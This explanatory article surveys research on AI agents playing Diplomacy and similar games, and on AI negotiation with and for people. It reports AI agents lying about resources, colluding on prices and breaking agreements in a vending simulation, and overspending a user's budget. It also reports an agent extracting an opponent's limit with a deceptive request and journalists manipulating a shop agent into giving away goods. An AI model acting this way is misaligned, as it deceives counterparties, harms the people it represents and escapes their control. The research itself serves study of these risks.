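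The danger is that orders chosen separately might not fit together. Xu and colleagues avoid this by starting from a policy for complete sets of orders, which they adapted from piKL. The value of an order for a single unit is then

q = log Σ exp(Q(a) + β log τ(a))

where Q is the expected score and τ the anchor policy, as in piKL, and β sets the anchor's influence. The sum covers every complete set a that contains this order and the orders already chosen. The model should pick each order with a probability proportional to exp(q). An order is therefore likely if it belongs to good complete sets.

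Suppose France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, and the policy for complete sets gives these probabilities:

| Army in Paris | Army in Marseilles | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves to Burgundy | Supports the move to Burgundy | 60% |
| Moves to Burgundy | Moves to Spain | 10% |
| Moves to Picardy | Supports a move to Burgundy | 5% |
| Moves to Picardy | Moves to Spain | 25% |

DipLLM should first send Paris to Burgundy with a probability of 60% + 10% = 70%. If it does, it should have Marseilles support the move with a probability of 60/70, or about 86%. Multiplying the two gives 60%, the same as in the table. Xu and colleagues prove that the probabilities always match in this way, so choosing orders one unit at a time loses nothing in theory. In practice the sum has too many terms to compute, so they estimate it from a single sampled set of orders.

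To produce training examples, DipNet played games against itself while piKL, anchored to DipNet, calculated the expected scores. Llama then learned to predict the order for each unit, with more weight on orders that had a high expected score (q). The researchers tested each part of the method by having one agent play against six copies of DipNet. The baseline was the usual 14.3%, an equal share among seven players.

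| Fine-tuned | Chooses one unit at a time | Score against six DipNets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 0.2% |
| Yes | No | 0.8% |
| No | Yes | 9.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 29.4% |

Fine-tuning barely helped until the model could make its choices one at a time. Without fine-tuning, this step-by-step format brought the model two thirds of the way to an equal share.

In games against a varied pool of programs, DipLLM scored an average of 23.0%, Cicero 20.8%, DORA 5.7% and DipNet 1.8%. But Cicero played without its messages or its planning, because Xu and colleagues switched off search for every agent to save time. When they switched Cicero's planning back on, DipLLM still scored more than an equal share, but its advantage was small. In one test, a lone DipLLM scored 16.7% against six Ciceros, and 20.2% when it also searched ahead.

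Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of the data that Cicero used. They estimated the amount of data from Cicero's use of graphics processors because its developers gave no exact figure. DipLLM also benefited indirectly from the human games that DipNet had learned from.

Fine-tuning gave DipLLM a large advantage over general-purpose models. In a pool with three such models, it averaged 60.7%, compared with 16.3% for o3-mini, 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% for GPT-4o. Newer models are much stronger than these three, so the gap may have narrowed. DipLLM can't negotiate, and none of its opponents were people.

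### A library of skills

A fine-tuned model stores what it has learned in its parameters, where nobody can easily read it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, also let their agent write down what it learns. Their system, COS-PLAY, has one agent that plays and another that maintains a *skill bank*. Both start from Qwen3-8B, another model with 8 billion parameters, and they improve together in a loop:

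1. The playing agent summarizes the position, looks up a suitable skill, notes its immediate aim and chooses its orders.
2. After the game, the second agent divides the record into segments, mainly where the aim or the situation changed.
3. It compares each segment with the existing skills. It uses matching segments to refine those skills and sets the others aside as possible new ones.
4. It merges near-duplicates and deletes skills that the player no longer uses.
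5. Reinforcement learning updates both agents, and the next games begin.

One Diplomacy skill, "Explore", applies at the start of the game or when the player has lost track of its neighbours' plans. The player scouts its borders until it has judged the intentions of at least three neighbours or someone attacks its home centres. The entry also lists the results the skill reliably produces. The player ended up with a fleet in the Adriatic in 5 of the 28 recorded uses, which the second agent considered too rare to include. By the end of training, the bank held 64 Diplomacy skills.

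Wu and colleagues first had GPT-5.4 play 60 example games for Qwen3-8B to imitate. The loop then ran for 25 rounds of 28 games each, with GPT-5-mini as the opponent. In the final test, the opponent was GPT-5.4, and each model played ten games as each country. Games stopped after 20 phases, which is at least four game years. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model playing against GPT-5.4 | Average centres at the end |
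| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.70 ± 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.16 ± 0.19 |
| COS-PLAY | 2.96 ± 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.72 ± 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B without extra training | 2.64 ± 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.46 ± 0.25 |

COS-PLAY did about as well as models that are probably many times its size, but none of them did well. A country starts with 3.1 centres on average, so COS-PLAY finished with slightly fewer centres than it started with. GPT-5.4 scored close to the 4.9 centres that seven equal players would average.

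The skills themselves added little in Diplomacy, where COS-PLAY gained 0.3 supply centres over the untrained model. Versions that lacked some part of the method scored between 2.56 and 2.89, and their error margins overlap COS-PLAY's. A model that was given the finished skill bank but hadn't trained alongside it scored 2.65, no better than the untrained model. The method worked better in single-player games such as 2048 and Candy Crush, where COS-PLAY outscored GPT-5.4. A routine that worked once in those games will usually work again, whereas its success in Diplomacy depends on what six other players do.

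### What good negotiators write

These scores show little about how the models negotiate. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* by sorting messages into eight tactics. They used Qwen3-8B to label the messages in 4,000 games between people on webDiplomacy. Its labels agreed moderately well with those of three experts on a sample of 128 messages from another set of human games. The table shows how strongly each tactic correlated with the number of centres a player gained that year.

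| Tactic | What the message does | Correlation with centres gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game move | Discusses plans and goals for moves | 0.24 |
| Rapport | Builds trust and mutual understanding | 0.20 |
| Share information | Reports what a third player has done | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | Speculates or justifies a move | 0.18 |
| Apologies | Expresses regret about past moves | 0.18 |
| Compliment | Praises the recipient or their moves | 0.15 |
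| Reassurance | Restores the recipient's confidence in their position | 0.15 |
| Personal thoughts | Reveals opinions or feelings | 0.13 |

All eight tactics seem to help, but players who write more use more of each, so Li and colleagues made a second estimate that accounted for message length. In that estimate, rapport and talk about moves still went with larger gains, reassurance and sharing information went with smaller gains, and personal thoughts made almost no difference. The estimate also let the effect of each tactic vary with message length, so the individual figures are hard to interpret.

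The tactics correctly predicted whether a player would gain centres about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centres, most clearly at five or six centres. This makes it less likely that winners talked more only because they were ahead. But a player with willing allies has more moves to discuss, so good relationships could lead to the talk as well as result from it.

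Li and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B, Magistral 24B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 to write the next reply in 1,000 of these human conversations. Magistral's mix of tactics was closest to people's, and the reasoning-trained Llama's was furthest. All three models used too little reassurance and rarely revealed personal thoughts. They wrote confident proposals with stock phrases about working together, while people hedged, teased each other, brought up old agreements and admitted when they were undecided.

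The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 18,420 human messages from turns after which the writer gained centres. This brought the models' style closer to people's, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. But the models only wrote single replies and never played a game, so it is unknown whether the new style would win them more centres. It might not, because reassurance, which the models used less than people did, was associated with smaller gains after accounting for message length. A more human style could still make people more willing to deal with a model, but the experiment didn't test this.

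### Talk makes small models steadier

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied how communication affects models in much simpler games. They used four older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2). Copies of each model played ten rounds against each other in four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each player sent a one-sentence, non-binding message before every round.

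Lorè and colleagues found that language models changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. They compared play with and without messages for each of 96 combinations of model, game and story around the game. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 combinations and less steady in five.

In games without talk, the small models Qwen and Granite switched actions in more than 90% of rounds, even in a game where one action was always better for both players. They weren't reciprocating, because both players usually switched at the same time. Letting the players talk ended most of this switching and made them choose the mutually beneficial pair of actions more often, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game.

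Lorè and colleagues replayed games with the messages changed to test whether a player switches less because of what its partner's message says or merely because its prompt contains more text. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points and an unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. When the unrelated text appeared to come from the partner, switching rose by 8.2 points. Qwen therefore responded to what its partner said. For Falcon, the real message and the unrelated text had almost the same effect, 4.4 and 4.8 points, so there is little sign that the message's content mattered.

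Messages can change a language model's behaviour even when they contain no information about the speaker's plans. Steadiness is also different from honesty, since a player that promises to cooperate and then defects in all ten rounds would count as perfectly steady.

### Voting for a winner

In a two-player game, the players have no one to form an alliance against. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) tested larger groups with a game inspired by the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they hold private conversations, make a speech to the group and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two, so a player who betrays others to survive may lose the votes of those they betrayed.

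Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and gave each model a skill rating, λ. The chance that model i wins a game is

λ_i / Σ_j λ_j

where the sum covers all seven players. GPT-5.5 was well ahead with a rating of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86. Against six models with a rating of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/11.64, or 48% of the time. It actually won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, where an average player would win one in seven.

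In final votes between finalists from different companies, models from a finalist's company were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for that finalist than other models were (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The preference was strongest among OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. The estimate for Anthropic's models was 3.7 points, which could easily be chance, and the estimates for Google's and xAI's models weren't statistically significant either.

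The names were anonymous, so the models couldn't use them to identify who had made each finalist. They may have been more convinced by arguments written in a style like their own, though the votes alone aren't enough to establish this. Whatever the cause, a model's results depend partly on who else is playing, much as a lone DORA struggled among agents with other habits. Murphy acknowledges that the ratings don't account for this. OpenAI had many models in the games, which may have helped GPT-5.5, although the preference seems too small to explain its whole lead.

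When models know which group others belong to, their favouritism seems to depend on how they have seen group members behave. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) describes tests in which 18 OpenAI and Claude models shared out points in small artificial societies. Models favoured their own group after watching its members favour one another. A group label alone had little effect once a model had to sacrifice something to give points away. Models that saw their own group favour the other group also favoured the other group.

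After a betrayal in these tests, a public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired the damage better than an apology or compensation. In the Diplomacy experiment by Duffy and colleagues, apologies were among the most effective methods. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Mistral-Small only had to improve a label and gave nothing up.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that, across a broader set of 38 games, models increasingly resemble each other in competitive play, but their willingness to cooperate still varies by company and model generation. An agent that has learned to cooperate with one company's models may therefore need to adjust to another's, or to a new version of the same model.

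### Why almost nobody made peace

Models can also seem unwilling to cooperate because a game's rules give them little reason to. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played a two-player war game in which each side sees only part of the map. A player can win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or by collecting enough uranium for a nuclear launch. The models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, sent 1,804 messages in 54 matches but reached very few agreements.

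| Offer | Times proposed | Times accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peace, which ends the match as a draw | 14 | 1 |
| Ceasefire for three turns | 46 | 3 |
| Ultimatum to surrender | 59 | 3 |

The scoring favored fighting on, so the models' failure to make peace does not necessarily mean they were stubborn or warlike. A win was worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a defeat 0. A player with probability p of winning expects 3p points from fighting on, so it should accept peace, which counts as a draw, only if p is below one third. The two players' chances add up to about 1, so at least one of them can always expect about 1.5 points or more from continuing. If both judge their chances correctly, they will never agree to peace.

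A ceasefire stopped ordinary attacks but still allowed a nuclear launch that required more uranium than usual, so accepting one could give the enemy time to finish its bomb. Only the ultimatum could benefit a losing player, because surrendering earned half a point while an ordinary defeat earned none. But players rarely knew they were losing, because each side's uranium was secret.

The only peace agreement came from a threat. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium needed for a launch and offered a draw. DeepSeek actually had 24, but GLM 5.2, which had 11, accepted. The draw gave DeepSeek 1 point, when it could probably have won 3 by playing on, since it needed only one more unit and had already found the enemy base.

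## Does skill in these games carry over to real negotiation with people?

The scoring in Ricci's war game gave the players little reason to make peace, whereas an ordinary sale gives both sides a reason to agree. If a seller would accept as little as $40 for a used chair and a buyer would pay up to $120, any price in between leaves both better off. The $80 gap is the *surplus* they have to divide, and they lose all of it if they fail to agree.

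Everyday bargaining also differs from a board game in what people want, who bears the result and what happens after the handshake.

| | Diplomacy | Buying a used chair | Supply contract | Work team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Supply centres | A good chair at a low price | Price, quality, delivery dates, low risk | Often still under discussion |
| Who bears the result | The player | The buyer and the seller | Two companies | The team and its employer |
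| If someone breaks a promise | Other players may retaliate | The buyer may demand a refund | A court can award damages | Colleagues may stop helping |
| Leaving without a deal | Neighbours remain neighbours | Easy | Possible until both sign | Possible but costly |

Companies don't need some of the suspicion that players learn in Diplomacy, because they can pay a deposit to a supplier they barely know and sue if nothing arrives. But courts can also hold a company to a careless agreement, which makes it more expensive. Cicero could drop a promise when it replanned, whereas Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate contracts with suppliers, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* points out that those contracts are binding. The companies may also need the same suppliers next year, while a player in an anonymous league can betray someone in one game and meet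 them as a stranger in the next.

An agent can haggle well and still fail the person it bargains for. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone. The buyer's agent got the price down from about $1,000 to $900 and bought the phone. In retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable, or about $20 on a $1,000 phone. The iPhone buyer's agent went over budget by $400, about 20 times that amount.

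### Trading rent for a longer lease

Suppose a tenant and a landlord are negotiating a one-year lease. The tenant would pay up to $1,400 a month, and the landlord would accept as little as $1,200. If they discuss only the rent, they have $200 a month to divide, and each dollar one gains comes from the other.

Now suppose they can also change the length of the lease. A two-year lease is worth an extra $150 a month to the landlord, who would avoid the cost of finding a new tenant. The tenant values flexibility and would need $50 a month to make up for the longer commitment. The landlord's minimum therefore falls to $1,050 and the tenant's maximum to $1,350, which leaves $300 to divide.

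| Deal | Tenant's monthly gain | Landlord's monthly gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year at $1,300 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| One year at $1,250 | $150 | $50 | $200 |
| Two years at $1,300 | $50 | $250 | $300 |
| Two years at $1,200 | $150 | $150 | $300 |

The last deal leaves the tenant and the landlord each $50 a month better off than the first. The tenant gives up flexibility worth $50 for a rent cut of $100, and the landlord gives up $100 in rent for a longer lease worth $150. Negotiators call this kind of exchange *logrolling*. Unlike a joint gain in Diplomacy, it doesn't leave anyone else worse off.

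Two people who argue only about rent will never find the extra $100, however tough or clever they are. They have to learn what the other side cares about, but sharing that information is risky. A landlord who admits that $1,050 would be enough for a two-year lease may get an offer of only $1,060.

### The MIT competition

The chair with the $80 surplus comes from an MIT-led competition held in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes how 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other 180,098 times. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026.

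In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. The two contracts covered several issues, so agents could gain by conceding on issues that mattered less to them in return for concessions on issues that mattered more. Each agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, once in each role. All of them ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so one agent could consistently outdo another only through its instructions. The organizers ranked agents by how much they gained, how much value the two sides created together, how satisfied the other side was and how few messages they needed.

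Agents reached a deal in 75% of negotiations over the table, 68% over the chair, 69% over employment and 63% over rent. In every negotiation that failed, a deal could have left both agents better off. In the chair scenario, the average pair lost about $26 of the $80 available because of failed negotiations. In the rental scenario, agents that failed to agree got 500 points each, while pairs that signed a contract got about 5,450 points in total. The totals for signed rental contracts typically varied by only a few hundred points, so signing a contract at all affected the total far more than how well the agents traded one issue for another.

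### How the researchers measured warmth

Vaccaro and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to rate every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for *warmth* (being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs) and for *dominance* (being firm and pressing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the instructions, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

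These ratings describe the entrants' instructions, which the agents might not have followed, so the team also analysed the transcripts. Agents with warm instructions asked more questions, thanked the other side more and used more positive language. Agents with dominant instructions had longer conversations, and long conversations ended without a deal more often.

### Why ruthless agents lost deals

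The table below uses the study's estimates to compare two agents whose instructions are equally dominant but differ by 50 points in warmth. It shows how much more or less the warmer agent gains for itself.

| Scenario | All negotiations | Only negotiations that ended in a deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table | +$6 | −$6 |
| Chair | +$3 | −$1 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | +228 points | −88 points |

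Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although their average deal was slightly worse (the $1 difference for the chair could be chance). The second column may exaggerate this disadvantage. If a cold agent closes only the easy deals, where the other side offers a lot, its average will be high. A warm agent that also closes some difficult deals will have a lower average, even though those deals are better than no deal.

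The agent called "The Art of the Deal" scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its instructions told it to lie, threaten and never show weakness. In one negotiation it wanted $140 for a chair, mocked the buyer's offers and refused to go lower. The buyer left to get a similar chair from a shop for $120. The seller could otherwise only return its chair for $40, so it gave up a possible gain of $80. According to MIT's announcement (GlobeNewswire, 2026), other agents routinely walked away from this one.

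Coldness seems to have hurt agents more than dominance did. In the three final-round scenarios, dominance had no significant effect on the chance of a deal once the researchers accounted for warmth, and in the chair scenario dominant agents earned slightly more. "Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, and did well on nearly every measure. It asked about the other side's feelings and plans, then used the answers to push for a better price. It sold one buyer the chair for $126 and a small cushion, although that buyer could have paid $120 at the shop.

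After seeing their preliminary-round results, many entrants changed their agents in the wrong direction, making them less warm and more dominant on average.

The effects are also modest. In the rental scenario, the warmth and dominance of both agents together explained only about 2% of the variation in points. Nobody assigned warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. Warmth may not always matter, either. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, who led the competition, says someone with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side is rude. A tenant with nowhere else to live, for example, can't walk away as easily as someone buying a chair.

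### Preparation and trickery

The overall winner, NegoMate, wrote a long analysis and then a plan before it started bargaining, and kept both hidden from its opponent. Its instructions were to rank its goals, work out its limits and consider what the other side probably wanted. The plan included an opening position, a target, a schedule of concessions and a bottom line. In one sale, it set a minimum of $100 for the chair. The buyer opened at $80 and they settled on $100, which gave NegoMate $60 of the $80 surplus.

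NegoMate ranked first in points earned, second in the other side's satisfaction and third in value created. It prepared by following standard advice for human negotiators. People rarely have time to follow all of that advice, but NegoMate could do so before each of its 392 negotiations per scenario. Unlike Cicero, it used the same language model to plan and to write its messages.

Another agent, "Inject+Voss", asked opponents to list their first, second and final offers, and assured them that it wouldn't be able to see the answers. One buyer replied that it would go up to $120, and the agent immediately accepted $120, taking the whole surplus. Inject+Voss came second in value claimed but ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction. A person would probably see through the request, so the agent's success against programs is weak evidence of how it would do against people.

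The competition couldn't show which models negotiate best because every entrant used the same one. Yale researchers addressed this with 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The university's announcement, covered in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), names neither the models nor the winner.

### People against an AI

Language models can negotiate about as well as trained people when the negotiation has clear rules. *PieArena* (2026) used cases taught in business schools, in which every possible agreement has a known value to each side. The researchers collected 167 negotiation sessions with people at an elite business school and concluded that the best language agents negotiate at the level of MBA students. The developers' own announcement, *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs*, makes the stronger claim that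 their agents outperformed trained Yale MBAs.

A shop run by an AI agent in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom did much worse. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. This was a harsh test because the journalists were trying to outwit the agent, but any shop open to the public faces a version of it, since many customers can try different stories and one good story may be enough. Bad deals are also easier to recognize in a business-school case, where the agent knows exactly what each outcome is worth.

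Models and people can also reach similar results in different ways. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and specially built statistical agents in a three-player trading game. Groups of people and groups of language models gained about the same amount in total, but the models traded more conservatively. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive offers, though others often rejected them.

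The trading game lasted nine turns, so a player whose offer failed could make another one. In the MIT competition, pushing too hard could end the whole negotiation. This difference may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other, since how aggressive an agent should be depends on what it loses when an offer is refused.

People seem better than language models at judging their bargaining power. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four language models, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adapted smoothly to the situation, while the models tended to start from an extreme position and aim for a fixed result, however much power they had. A model selling something this way could ask too much of a buyer who can easily go elsewhere and too little of one who can't.

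### People who bargain through an AI

*Project Deal* describes how Anthropic let its employees trade their belongings in December 2025 through agents based on its model Claude. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Participants liked the experience and said they would pay for such a service.

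Anthropic ran the market four times and used one run for the real exchange. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, all 69 agents in that run used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The stronger model got better deals, and because chance decided who got which model, differences between the owners are unlikely to explain the gap. People with the weaker model didn't notice that they were worse off. Someone who sells a snowboard through an agent never sees the price that a better agent would have got, whereas a Diplomacy player can count everyone's centres after every turn.

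A second experiment tested how well agents understood the people they represented. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books. When these were compared in pairs, the agents put 61% of the pairs in the same order as their owners did, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well with what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they didn't know enough about their owners' tastes.

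An agent that bargains for you can be wrong about what you want, and more skill at bargaining can't fix that. If it believes you like crime novels but you prefer poetry, it will work hard to get you the wrong book. A Diplomacy agent doesn't have this problem because the rules of the game define winning.

Anthropic replayed the trading with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected results more than the instructions did. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reported that agents told to bargain hard got slightly better deals. More cooperative agents sometimes accepted a book their owner liked less so that everyone would get something. That helps the group, but the owner may not have agreed to be so generous.

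### Telling people that the other side is an AI

People will increasingly have to bargain with other people's AI agents. A columnist in The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes how Meta's agent Muse offered to phone an internet provider and ask for a lower bill. An employee who is told that the caller is a program might treat it differently from a customer.

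Evidence from Diplomacy suggests that people would negotiate differently if they knew they were dealing with an AI. People who knew that Cicero might be in their game were suspicious of it, but that study had no comparison group who didn't know. The MIT competition provides no evidence on this question because no people took part in its negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest randomly assigning people to negotiate with a person or an AI. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would also have to give two groups the same AI and tell only one group that it was an AI.

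A buyer who is told that the other negotiator is a program might distrust its claims about a chair and leave, which would lower the number of deals. The buyer might instead find it easier to refuse a bad offer without worrying about being rude, which would mainly change the price.

### Are games good practice?

Skill in games could carry over because games teach an agent to plan, to predict what others will accept and to choose words that serve a goal. The agent can play thousands of times and use its score to learn which habits work. NegoMate won largely through preparation, which supports the idea that these skills are useful outside Diplomacy. *PieArena* shows that general-purpose models can apply similar skills against people, at least when someone has already worked out what each outcome is worth.

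Critics can reply that games leave out the parts of negotiation that are hardest for agents. The iPhone buyer's agent could get a discount but didn't stick to a budget. The agents in Project Swap could trade but didn't know enough about their owners. Practice at Diplomacy wouldn't have helped with either problem, because a Diplomacy agent has no client.

Games may also reward dishonesty. Inc. Russia reports on a simulation by Andon Labs in which three language models ran competing vending machines and nobody enforced their agreements. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and made up cheaper offers to push its suppliers' prices down. Real shops could face prosecution just for agreeing on a minimum price. The models knew they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently with real money.

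A game's rules affect whether agents learn to be dishonest. Kramár and colleagues' agents did better by keeping their contracts once other agents punished those who broke them. The MIT competition scored agents on their opponents' satisfaction as well as on price, which kept Inject+Voss from winning. Designers can therefore make honesty advantageous, but it is harder to write rules that account for a customer's unstated wishes.

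The agents in the MIT competition and in Anthropic's markets were general-purpose models with written instructions, and nobody had trained them specifically on Diplomacy. Their results show which skills are useful in negotiation, but not whether an agent can learn those skills from a board game. A direct test would train one copy of a model on Diplomacy, leave another unchanged, and have both bargain with people over something those people really wanted to buy.
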